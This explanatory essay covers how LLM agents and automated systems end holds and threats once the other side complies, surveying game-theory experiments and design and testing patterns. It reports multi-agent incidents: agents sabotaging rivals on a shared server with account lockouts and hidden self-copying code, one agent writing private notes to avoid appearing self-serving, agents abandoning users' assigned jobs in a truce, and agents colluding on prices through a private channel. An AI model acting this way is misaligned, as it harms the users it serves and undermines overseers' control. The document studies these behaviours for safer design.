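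In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested how errors affect strategies that models wrote in advance. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, then turned them into programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the payoffs used here. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. A simulation then let successful types spread through a population of 12 until one type had taken over.

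Errors helped the aggressive strategies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the plainest prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies won in 2% of populations without errors and 24% with them. Each type started with a third of the population, so aggressive strategies would win about 33% of the time by chance. They exceeded that in only three of the 12 combinations. The error rate was high, with each player making about 100 wrong moves per match. The study supports the point that errors erode cooperation, but it tested fixed programs, not agents that could reconsider during a game.

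When models choose each move themselves, a long memory can keep them retaliating against each other. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven openly available models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the agents were shown, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when shown two past rounds and 20.6% when shown 80.

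Liu and colleagues propose that one stray defection provokes a retaliation, and that both then stay in the visible history for many rounds, making further defection more likely. To test this, they replaced the history with invented cooperative records of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history, and not merely its length, caused the decline in cooperation. Asking the models to choose without first writing out their reasoning often reduced the decline as well.

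Deleting old grievances is a crude remedy, because an agent with an invented record would also fail to notice a rival that really was attacking it. A short memory isn't enough by itself either, since tit-for-tat agents remember only one round and can still feud indefinitely, and agents with no history mostly defected. In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time however much history they could see, so a long memory doesn't necessarily cause a feud.

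An agent can also stand down promptly when its rival clearly backs off. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which each player picked a quantity, and picking more raised its own profit at the other's expense. When the experimenters raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5.0. When they then cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75, a cooperative level.

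This was an easy test in two ways. The opponent did more than stop, because 2.5 was well below the agent's own cooperative choice. The result therefore doesn't show whether a return to 3.75 would have been enough. The opponent also followed a script and never retaliated for the agent's retaliation, so the two could not get stuck retaliating against each other.

### Apologies and what follows them

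An apology between language models could establish who was at fault, as standing does in contrite tit-for-tat. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running the same model how a previous round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move.

The table shows what happened when one agent had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

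| Model | Apologising agent cooperated next | Wronged agent cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini's result resembles the first step of contrition, in which the offender cooperates and the victim often retaliates once. The experiment stopped after that move, so it is unknown whether the feud would then have ended. Mistral's apologies did not reliably predict its behaviour. It apologised even after the other agent had exploited it, yet when the agents knew only the latest outcome, all 30 of those games ended with both defecting.

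Given a scripted account of a round in which both agents had defected, GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents on both sides nearly always apologised and then cooperated. That would get them out of the mail servers' deadlock, which tit-for-tat players can escape only through an error. This result is much more peaceful than *CoopEval*'s, perhaps because these agents could exchange messages, although the models and games also differed. Reading about one bad round is also a milder test than going through a long feud.

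In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on part of the other agent's penalty. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents did this after a one-sided defection, mutual cooperation always followed. For Claude, it followed 3 of the 14 apologies in which the agent took on some of the penalty and 9 of the 16 in which it didn't. Because the agents chose whether to take on a penalty, these figures don't show whether doing so helped or harmed cooperation.

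Some peace offers failed because an agent confused the moves. In one game, a Claude agent apologised and proposed that both sides cooperate by choosing Option A, but Option A was the option to defect, and both sides chose it.

### Three agents on one server

Real agents can do more to retaliate than choose between two labelled options. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an experiment, published in August, in which the company gave three copies of one model incompatible jobs. Working on a shared server, each copy had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

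With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts, set up programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised hostile code, some of which could copy itself.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
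| Force | One agent locks the others out, for example by removing their access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take any further part |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict has no resolution when the episode ends |

The newest model in the comparison, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

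Mythos 5 had a high truce rate but was not gentle throughout. In some episodes with Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the group reached a truce. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. The reversals are still evidence about whether agents stand down, because an agent that had already won gave up its advantage.

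The first hostile steps look like the misread moves that cause contrite tit-for-tat to fail. Each agent saw its work disappear and thought it was being attacked, but the other agent was only following its own instructions. In many of the successful episodes, agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders and left written apologies. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly" while its peers had acted with integrity. Such an admission settles who was at fault, which two contrite players can't do if each is sure it did nothing wrong.

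The jobs differed from a prisoner's dilemma in that no outcome let all three agents succeed. The agents could therefore stand down only if at least two of them abandoned their instructions, or if all three stopped and asked a person. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider the other agents' goals.

### What the truces show about standing down

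In many of these truces, agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Removing the code matters because an automatic attack continues even after the agent that started it decides to stop. The vending-machine agents never withdrew a threat and told the other side, so these truces are better evidence that language-model agents can complete the last step of a release.

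The four categories do not measure how long such attacks continued after a rival gave up. Suppose agent A gives up after 50 minutes, but a program that agent B left running keeps shutting down A's work until the two agree to a truce at 90 minutes. If B meant the attack to last only until A stopped interfering, A was under a false hold for 40 minutes. Anthropic's results would show only a truce at 90 minutes.

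When a truce is classed as passivity, the agents that withdrew have arguably complied, but the category doesn't indicate whether the remaining agent removed its attacks or left them running. After a settlement by force, the lockout stays in place unless someone reverses it. A 98% truce rate is therefore compatible with either short or long release delays.

Agents can also agree to a truce that leaves some of their users worse off. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they agreed to keep whichever of the three versions ran fastest. The agent working in the language Rust proposed this partly because it expected Rust to win, and in its private notes it warned itself not to appear to be choosing the measure to suit itself. The other two lost and gave up the jobs their users had assigned. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post about the experiment, objects that the agents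 had no authority to settle this among themselves. Asking humans to intervene seems a better form of truce in this setting, because the agents stop fighting without deciding whose instructions count.

The same post argues that the conflict was built into the test. The researchers gave the agents contradictory jobs and enough control of the server to lock one another out. The post says these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* also says the agents were deliberately set up to conflict. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment, but it describes no particular case.

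The objection is right that the 120 episodes don't show how often company agents will receive incompatible orders, or how often they will have such extensive access when they do. But it weakens the comparison between models less, because all of them faced the same conflict and some ended it far more often than others.

It is unclear whether truces would hold between agents running on different models. All three agents in each episode were copies of one model, so an agent inclined to stand down met two others with the same inclination. Even similar agents don't always cooperate, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic also ran, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

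Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers want agents that resist exploitation and avoid needless turf wars, but that these aims conflict. Training agents to resist exploitation may make them hold on to their goals more stubbornly, while training them to get along may make them collude. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, for example, agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round.

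An agent offering a truce to an unfamiliar rival would also face the problem that generous tit-for-tat has with unconditional defectors. Apologising and removing its defences works well if the rival does the same, but the rival could use the pause to lock it out. Anthropic's experiment included no agent built to break a truce, so it can't show whether Mythos 5 would notice the betrayal or offer peace again.

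## Designing a reliable release

The design of Anthropic's experiment did not require agents to remove their attacks, and only some did. A designer who wants a dependable release has to write down two requirements. The system must not release anyone before they comply, and it must release them within a fixed time *T* after they do.

### The two requirements

Both can be written exactly in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing what a program does over time. In the formulas below, G means "at every moment", F≤*T* means "at some moment within the next *T*", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The weak until, written "*a* W *b*", means that *a* stays true until *b* becomes true, or forever if *b* never does.

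| Requirement | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| No release without compliance | G(start → (¬release W met)) | After a hold starts, the system does not release it until the other side has met the condition |
| Release within *T* of compliance | G((held ∧ met) → F≤*T* release) | Whenever a hold is in force and the other side has met the condition, release follows within *T* |

Both formulas adapt templates from Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of common requirements. The simplest template for the first formula, "¬release W met", covers only the first release. Once one target has complied, it permits any number of later releases without compliance. The version in the table applies the requirement afresh to each hold.

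The catalogue's template for the second requirement specifies only that release follows eventually. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) point out that designers tend to read "eventually" as if it had a time limit, although the formula sets none.

The first requirement is a safety property, meaning that it forbids something. Alpern and Schneider (1985) explain in *Defining Liveness* that a program that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing it does later can repair the breach. If a system unblocks an outdated laptop at 3:00, it has broken the rule even if it blocks the laptop again at 3:05.

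A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. No finite log can prove a violation, because the required event could still happen after the log ends. For example, a laptop that has stayed blocked for ten years after its update has not yet violated "release eventually".

Adding the limit *T* makes the second requirement a bounded liveness property. It still requires an event, but a log can now show that the event is late. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response with a deadline therefore has many characteristics of a safety property, provided that time keeps moving forward. In practice, the clock should run outside the system under test, because a program whose own clock has frozen will not detect that it has missed a deadline.

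Neither requirement is enough by itself.

| System | No release without compliance | Release within *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Never releases anyone | Always satisfied | Broken by the first target that complies |
| Releases everyone immediately | Broken by the first target that has not complied | Always satisfied |
| Releases each target when a genuine report of compliance arrives | Always satisfied | Broken if a report is lost or late |

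A system that never releases anyone makes no false releases, so a team that tests only for false releases could give it a perfect score even though it holds everyone who should be released.

### Why a lost message can't be designed away

The third system in the table can't guarantee both requirements if messages can disappear. Suppose an owner updates a laptop and the report is lost. When *T* runs out, the server has received exactly what it would have received if the owner had done nothing, so a program with fixed rules must act the same way in both cases. It will either keep the block on a laptop that was updated or lift the block on one that wasn't.

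Agreement between two sides is harder still. In the two generals problem, two parts of an army can win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes what happens when General A proposes a dawn attack to General B. A won't attack without knowing that B received the proposal, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that too, and so on.

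No number of acknowledgements is enough for both generals to attack safely. If some exchange were enough, there would be a shortest one. The general who sends its last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack too, even if the message never comes. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would have worked, which is a contradiction. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, any correct protocol guarantees that "neither general ever attacks", which corresponds to the system that never releases anyone.

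The two mail servers that blocked each other would be in the generals' position if each were set to unblock only at the same moment as the other. To avoid this, one server can unblock first, as a generous strategy would. That server will accept some junk mail if the other doesn't follow.

Random numbers can also reduce the risk of disagreement, though only slowly in the worst case. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study protocols in which the parties use random numbers and an adversary chooses which messages to destroy without seeing those numbers. They prove that no protocol with *n* rounds of messages can guarantee a chance of disagreement below 1/*n*, and an existing protocol achieves 1/*n*. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% therefore takes an increase from 10 rounds to 100.

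Ordinary faults are usually easier to handle than an adversary. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, sending it five times leaves one chance in 100,000 that none arrives. The designer still has to decide what the system should do if it receives nothing. A time limit settles this in advance, and both sides can tell when it has passed without exchanging another message.

### Holds that expire unless renewed

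A lease is a right that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer has a lease on a file, nobody else can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes and can't approve a change, the change waits only until the lease runs out.

A hold can work the same way. The firewall or other device that enforces the block stores an end time and lifts the block then, unless the central system that imposed it sends a renewal. If the central system crashes, the block lasts at most one more term. The timer has to run on the enforcing device because a timer on the central system would stop in the crash.

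Short lease terms limit the harm from a failure but require more renewals. Gray and Cheriton measured file traffic while one workstation rebuilt a large program. Compared with checking the server at every use, a ten-second lease removed 90% of the traffic needed to keep copies up to date and 27% of the server's total traffic. Total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than it would have been with leases that never expired, so longer terms would have saved little more.

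Their paper also describes "false sharing", a problem close to a false hold, in which a lease delays someone's change to a file although the leaseholder is no longer using it. Shorter lease terms make this rarer. While a change is waiting, the server also grants no new leases on that file, since otherwise the wait might never end. A similar rule would help a blocked laptop, because the system could refuse to renew the block while it has a report of compliance that it hasn't examined.

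The two sides' clocks may disagree, so Gray and Cheriton shorten the time the leaseholder can count on to allow for clock error and message delay. A lender that promises a borrower's car will start by 6:00 should similarly set the device to release the car a few minutes earlier.

The main drawback of expiry is that a hold can end before the target has complied. The designer has to weaken the first requirement to "¬release W (met ∨ expired)", where ∨ means "or", and accept some false releases. A target may also exploit the expiry rule. For example, if the server renews a block only when the laptop reports an old version of Windows, the owner can escape by keeping the laptop offline until the block expires.

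Automatic expiry suits holds that are easy to reimpose. When the hold on an infected laptop expires, the system should alert a person instead of reconnecting the machine. Each renewal also has to depend on a new check, because a program that renews every hold automatically will keep them all in place indefinitely.

### A separate identifier for every hold

A company that lists every reason for disabling an account can also give each hold its own identifier, condition and expiry date, so that a release ends only the specified hold.

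Identifiers also protect against messages that arrive late. Suppose a system blocks a laptop on Monday (hold 17) and sends a release on Tuesday, which gets stuck in a queue. On Wednesday it blocks the laptop again for a different reason (hold 18). If the delayed message is just "unblock this laptop", it lifts Wednesday's block by mistake, whereas "end hold 17" leaves hold 18 in place. The system can also safely send "end hold 17" several times in case some of the messages are lost.

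Leases take little storage. In 1989, Gray and Cheriton estimated about one kilobyte for a computer with a hundred leases. They noted that a server could save space by covering several files with one lease, but this would cause more conflicts between users.

The larger cost is maintenance. Every additional record is one more that someone can forget to close, so identifiers work best with expiry dates.

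### Receipts for compliance

A receipt confirms to the target that its evidence arrived. It should include the hold's identifier, the time, and anything the target still has to do. A borrower who has paid could show such a receipt to a repossession agent whose order is out of date.

Halpern and Moses' analysis explains why one receipt is usually enough. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. Once the borrower's notice arrives, the lender knows about the payment, and once the lender's receipt arrives, the borrower knows that the lender knows. The lender can't be sure that the receipt arrived, but it can still release the car because the release doesn't depend on the borrower acting at the same moment.

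If no receipt arrives, either the notice or the receipt may have been lost. The borrower should resend the notice with the same payment reference, without repeating the payment. A receipt that confirms only that a message arrived doesn't show that the hold has ended, so the lender should send a separate confirmation when it has.

### A fresh check before each escalation

A check immediately before the next step could have prevented many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats and USASF's wrongful repossessions. The check has to use the original source, such as the storeroom or the bank account, because the system's own record may be wrong.

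Suppose 2% of the borrowers facing repossession pay each day. If the lender checks their accounts three days before the agents arrive, about 6% will have paid by the time they get there. If it checks one hour before, fewer than 0.1% will have. Some borrowers will still pay in that last hour, so the lender also needs a way to recall the agents.

Constant checking can burden a server. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, checking at every use accounted for 30% of the server's traffic. But a system escalates much less often than a computer opens files, and each escalation can do much more damage, so the extra check is usually worth making. The designer must also decide what the system does if the source is unavailable. Postponing the escalation is normally safer, although a target that controls the source could then avoid escalation by switching it off.

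### Trial release

Some conditions are hard to verify while a hold is in force. Programmers face this problem with a circuit breaker, which stops a program from sending requests to a failing service. An "open" breaker blocks every request. After a set time, it becomes "half-open" and lets a few through. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a set number of consecutive successes restores normal service, and a single failure blocks requests again. Microsoft (2025) lists default settings that keep the breaker open for five seconds before the trial.

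Requiring more successes reduces false releases but increases false holds. If a healthy service answers 99% of requests, it passes a trial of five requests about 95% of the time but a trial of fifty only 61% of the time. A service that still fails half of its requests passes the shorter trial about 3% of the time and almost never passes the longer one. Allowing one failure in the trial of fifty would shorten false holds, but a slightly faulty service would also pass more often.

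The stock exchanges' price bands make trial reopenings less dangerous, and a company could similarly limit the risk of a trial by restoring a repaired laptop's access to email before its access to payroll. A trial is a poor choice when one failure could be fatal, as it would be if an autonomous weapon tested whether a soldier had really surrendered by giving him a chance to shoot.

Repeated attempts can also keep postponing the end of a hold. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* describes several parts of a program calling the same failing service. The first failed call sets the time of the next trial, and the guidance warns against letting later calls delay it endlessly. The same rule would help an owner who keeps trying to open email on a blocked laptop, since those attempts are not evidence that the laptop is unsafe.

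### Escrow and hashed time-locks

Escrow ties release to proof by having a third party hold the disputed property. A buyer might deposit the price with an escrow company, which pays the seller on proof of delivery or returns the money if the deadline passes without it. Neither side has to trust the other's promise, but both have to trust the escrow company, pay its fee and accept its view of the evidence.

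A hashed time-lock contract can replace the third party when a secret code is enough to end the hold. It relies on a hash function, which turns the code into a kind of fingerprint. Anyone can check a code against its fingerprint, but nobody can practically work out the code from the fingerprint. A lender that has disabled a car could use such a contract as follows:

1. The lender creates a one-time code that will start the car and publishes the code's fingerprint.
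2. The borrower locks a $200 payment in a program on a public ledger. The program will pay the lender if it publishes a matching code by noon on Friday.
3. The lender publishes the code and collects the $200.
4. The borrower reads the code from the ledger and starts the car.

If the lender does nothing, the borrower can take the $200 back after the deadline. The lender can't keep the payment and withhold the code, which removes much of the doubt that discouraged WannaCry's victims. The release also doesn't depend on an employee noticing the payment.

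The contract still has gaps. It checks that the code matches the fingerprint, not that the code starts the car, so the borrower needs separate evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the right code. If the lender is slow, the borrower's money stays locked until Friday. And if the lender publishes the code just before noon but the ledger processes it too late, the borrower may end up with both the code and the money. A longer deadline makes that less likely but locks up the money for longer.

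Code on a ledger can't check many conditions, such as whether a parcel contains the right goods or whether a soldier has put down a rifle. Someone has to enter these facts into the contract, and a mistaken entry can automatically trigger the wrong payment.

### A human who can release

Every automatic rule will meet a case its designer did not expect, so someone should be able to end a hold by hand. AWS recommends that administrators be able to force a circuit breaker open or closed. It suggests doing this by changing the expiry time in the database, so the manual release uses the same record as the automatic one.

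A release made outside that record may not last. If a technician unblocks a laptop directly while the database still lists it as noncompliant, the next automatic check may block it again. The technician should instead close the hold by its identifier and record the reason. The system should then require new evidence before imposing another hold.

Releasing holds manually takes staff time, and people under a hold may have to wait for office hours. Impostors can also talk staff into lifting a hold. Giving staff a limited power, such as unblocking one laptop for a day while someone investigates, reduces the damage from a mistaken decision.

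### Surrogate goals

The patterns so far make false holds rarer or shorter. A surrogate goal instead makes a threat less harmful if someone carries it out, including by mistake. Because the surrogate goal protects the target, the target's side has to adopt it.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses, or if Alice carries out the threat even after it complies, Bob's business is unharmed.

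In the compliance rule, the agent acts as if *h*, the harm from punishment, were unchanged, while the harm to Bob falls to zero. Alice loses no bargaining power, so she has less reason to object than if Bob's agent refused to give in to any threat. She must believe, however, that the agent cares about the burned money. She also has no reason to switch threats, because both cost her $100 and work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat.

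The paper, published in April 2026, tested whether language models can follow such a goal. It used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each of its 101 scenarios had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. A successful agent would give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, without becoming more willing to give in to the pointless one.

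The researchers compared four methods:

- **A prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer money-burning threats as it would ordinary ones.
- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether a message contained a money-burning threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary version, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not know when it responded that the original threat was harmless.
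- **A trained version of the three-step procedure** used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the prompt much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects in a separate test of 1,216 situations without threats, where the agent could act to stop money from being burned. An agent that took its surrogate goal too literally might waste resources on this. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and a little over 5 for the prompt when the models reasoned before answering. When they answered immediately, the prompt changed their choices by more than 10 points.

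These results support the three-step procedure, with some reservations. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might call the police or make a counter-offer. It is unclear what the equivalent of those responses would be for a harmless threat. The experiment also had no live opponent, so it did not test whether people or agents making threats would switch to the harmless version.

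A surrogate goal also works less well for a hold that is already doing harm. An employer blocks an outdated laptop partly to protect company email, and burning money would not protect it. Surrogate goals are suited to threats whose only purpose is to pressure the target.

### An agent that demands a refund

A small system can use most of these patterns together. Suppose a customer has returned a £60 coat, the shop has not refunded the money, and the customer asks a language-model agent to get the refund. The only threat the agent may make is to ask the card company to reverse the payment. The specification below counts days from the first demand.

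| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Every message and dispute carries the reference R-17 |
| Condition | The shop pays £60 to the customer's card. The agent can't add compensation, a new deadline or a demand for an apology |
| Evidence | A completed £60 credit from the shop appears in the card account. A message saying that the refund is on its way changes the record to "pending" and pauses escalation once, for five working days |
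| Escalation check | On day 14 or later, a program reads the card account and the inbox no more than five minutes before the agent opens a dispute. If either is unavailable, the agent waits |
| Expiry | On day 30 the agent stops making demands and passes any open dispute to the customer, who can close it or renew the demand after a fresh check |
| Closing message | Within 24 hours of the credit appearing, the agent withdraws any dispute and tells everyone it contacted that the matter is closed |

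The first message should include the assurance as well as the threat. It could tell the shop that the agent will open a dispute if the £60 has not arrived by day 14, and will close the matter within 24 hours if the money has arrived.

The "pending" status supplies the "not yet" entry that the vending-machine agents lacked. A dishonest shop could also use it to delay, so the agent accepts it only once. The shop gains five working days at most, which does much less harm than disputing a refund already on its way.

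The program checks the card account every six hours to meet the 24-hour limit. If the first two checks after the credit appears fail, the third still comes within 18 hours of the credit, which leaves six hours to close the demand. If all checks fail for a full day, the agent should tell the customer and stop making threats until the account is available again.

The surrounding program should store the record and control the dispute tool, leaving the language model to write the messages. The model then can't open a dispute just because its last few emails sounded angry. It could still add a new threat to a routine reminder, so the program should use fixed wording for any sentence that announces a consequence. This will make the agent sound less natural, but it will prevent it from raising the claim to £30,000.

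When the refund arrives, the agent first withdraws the dispute and waits for the card company's confirmation. It then sends the shop its closing message:

"We have received your £60 refund. Demand R-17 is closed, we have withdrawn the card dispute, and we will take no further action on it."

If the card company has not confirmed the withdrawal after 20 hours, the agent instead tells the shop that it has received the refund and asked the card company to end the dispute. It keeps resending the withdrawal under the same reference until the card company confirms it, and only then marks R-17 as closed.

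The rules can still fail if the shop tries to comply but sends the refund to the wrong card, because the credit will never appear where the agent is looking. If the shop replies with proof of payment, the agent should stop escalating and show the proof to the customer, who can trace the money or close the demand by hand.

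## Testing whether a system stands down

A test can show whether the refund agent will close demand R-17 only if a test shop pays the £60 and the test continues afterwards. Ordinary tests often stop too soon. Some check only that a block starts when it should, and others end as soon as the agent reaches its goal. Vals AI's refund runs would have ended with the refund, and a PRESENT negotiation ends when an agent accepts a proposal.

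Testers who count only successes can still miss the fault in a longer run. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, had six AI systems work as personal assistants for 60 simulated days, on matters such as an insurance premium wrongly listed as unpaid. Agents using five of the systems tried 106 times to repeat an operation that had already gone through. The repeats affected 69 task attempts, 40 of which counted as successes. One Gemini agent acted on day 6, learned the next day that the action had worked, and still reused the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13.

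*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, describes a similar gap in two benchmarks. One tests whether an agent knows that a stored fact is out of date, but not whether it then avoids acting on that fact. The other tests whether a deletion spreads through the agent's memory, but not whether the agent undoes actions it took because of the deleted fact. An agent could pass both and still leave a card dispute open.

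### The test table

A test should vary how and when the other side complies. The table applies this to R-17, which allows the agent to open a dispute from day 14 and gives it 24 hours to close the demand once the money arrives.

| Compliance | What the shop does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Credits £60 on day 9 | Close the demand and tell the shop |
| Partial | Credits £45 on day 9 | Acknowledge the £45 and demand only the other £15 |
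| Early | Credits £60 an hour before the first demand | Send no demand |
| Late | Credits £60 on day 15, before the agent has opened a dispute | Close the demand without opening one |
| Feigned | Writes on day 9 that the refund is on its way, but never pays | Pause once for five working days, then continue |
| Reported through another channel | Refunds the wrong card and posts proof in the customer's account on its website | Stop escalating and show the customer the proof |
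| Made after escalation | Credits £60 on day 18, with a dispute already open | Withdraw the dispute, then tell everyone the agent contacted |
| None | Never pays | Open a dispute after a fresh check, and stop on day 30 |

Some holds, unlike the £60 demand, can't be partly lifted. If an owner fixes one of two faults on a blocked laptop, the laptop should stay blocked, but the next message should list only the remaining fault.

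The test in the row about another channel is probably harder than it looks. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic tasks, agents did worse in a changing world than in an unchanging one even when they received every update they needed, worse again when they had to find the updates themselves, and worse still when unrelated events were mixed in. A test that puts news of the payment straight into the agent's next prompt will therefore tend to underestimate false holds.

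A report can also come from someone with no authority to end the matter. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in group chats by scoring whether an assistant checks with the person it made a promise to before treating the promise as cancelled. For R-17, if the shop writes that the customer has agreed to drop the refund, the agent should confirm this with the customer.

### The four measures

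| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False-hold rate | Of the runs in which the target complied, the share in which the system had not released it within the time limit *T* |
| False-release rate | Of the runs in which the target never complied, the share in which the system released it anyway |
| Release delay | The time from compliance to release |
| Demands sent after compliance | The number of messages that repeat, raise or enforce the demand after the target has complied |

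Without the limit *T*, every system would have a false-hold rate close to 100%, because no release is instant. If the agent closes the demand on day 5 but the shop doesn't pay until day 9, that is also a false release, and testers should list such cases separately.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two rates should be considered together. Agents had to watch simulated websites for an event, such as a share price reaching $500, and report it when it happened. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happened, so the right response was to keep watching. GPT-4o, using a tool that pauses for a set time, handled all 20 correctly. It succeeded in only 53% of the tasks where the event did happen and the agent only had to watch and report. A program that always reported an event just before the end of each task would fail all 20 but could pass many of the others.

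The 47% of failures includes reports that came too early, so it is not a false-hold rate. GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped watching even though it correctly wrote that the event had not happened, so the error was in its decision to stop.

Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. If the target complies in only 5% of test runs, a system that never releases anyone is right 95% of the time.

Release delay is misleading if testers leave out the runs that never ended in a release. Maldaner and colleagues calculated reaction times from successful tasks only. With a tool that waits for a stated change on the page, the median reaction time was 22.8 seconds for GPT-4o and 51.7 seconds for GPT-5.4, but GPT-4o completed 48% of all tasks, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. Different servers may explain some of the gap in speed. A better summary is the share of compliant targets released within an hour, a day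 and a week, which keeps the stuck ones in the total.

Reducing the delay can also raise costs. In tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 reacted about 16 seconds sooner with the pausing tool than with the waiting tool, but the median cost per task was $4.65 with the pausing tool and $0.48 with the waiting tool.

Counting demands distinguishes a single stray reminder from a long series of them. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes an agent that assumed an irrigation schedule existed and searched for it more than 20 times under guessed names. If those searches had been demands, a false-hold rate would have recorded them as one failure.

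### Model checking the release rule

A model checker is a program that explores every state a design can reach. Suppose a programmer writes a simplified version of R-17 with no expiry date and these rules:

| Current record | When notice of the credit arrives | When day 14 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Changes to closed | Changes to disputed |
| Disputed | No change | No change |
| Closed | No change | No change |

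The checker combines each possible status of the record with whether the shop has paid, which gives six combinations. Starting from "open, unpaid", it can reach four of them. One is "disputed, paid", and nothing leads out of it, so the record stays at "disputed" for good. The checker reports the path to that combination: day 14 passes, the agent opens a dispute, and the shop pays.

A test in which the shop pays on day 9 would not reveal this problem. A test for false releases would also miss it. The checker can't reach "closed, unpaid", so the design meets the requirement that it never release without compliance.

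Letting a disputed record close when the notice arrives removes the stuck state. But if the checker also allows the notice to get lost, it reaches the state "open, paid", and the agent then disputes a refund the customer already has. The full R-17 avoids this because it regularly checks the card account and doesn't depend on a notice.

Yang and colleagues look for similar faults in recorded runs of agent teams. One is the "orphaned event", which disappears before any agent can act on it, as the credit notice does when the record is "disputed". Recorded runs reveal only faults that occurred, whereas a model checker covers every path in the design. But a model checker can't predict what a language model will write, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Ten separate demands with six combinations each produce about 60 million combinations in total.

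### Losing or delaying the message

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose. R-17 depends on four messages: the notice of the credit, the request to withdraw the dispute, the card company's confirmation, and the closing message to the shop. A tester can drop, delay or duplicate each one, which makes 12 tests. In one test, for example, the tester drops the withdrawal request and checks that the agent sends it again.

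By choosing the right delay, a tester can create cases that would almost never occur by chance. The agent may open a dispute up to five minutes after checking the account, so the shop could pay in between. A payment at a random moment in a 30-day run has about a 1 in 8,640 chance of landing in a given five-minute gap, but a tester can put it there every time. The rules allow the agent to open a dispute in this case, but it should withdraw the dispute after the next account check.

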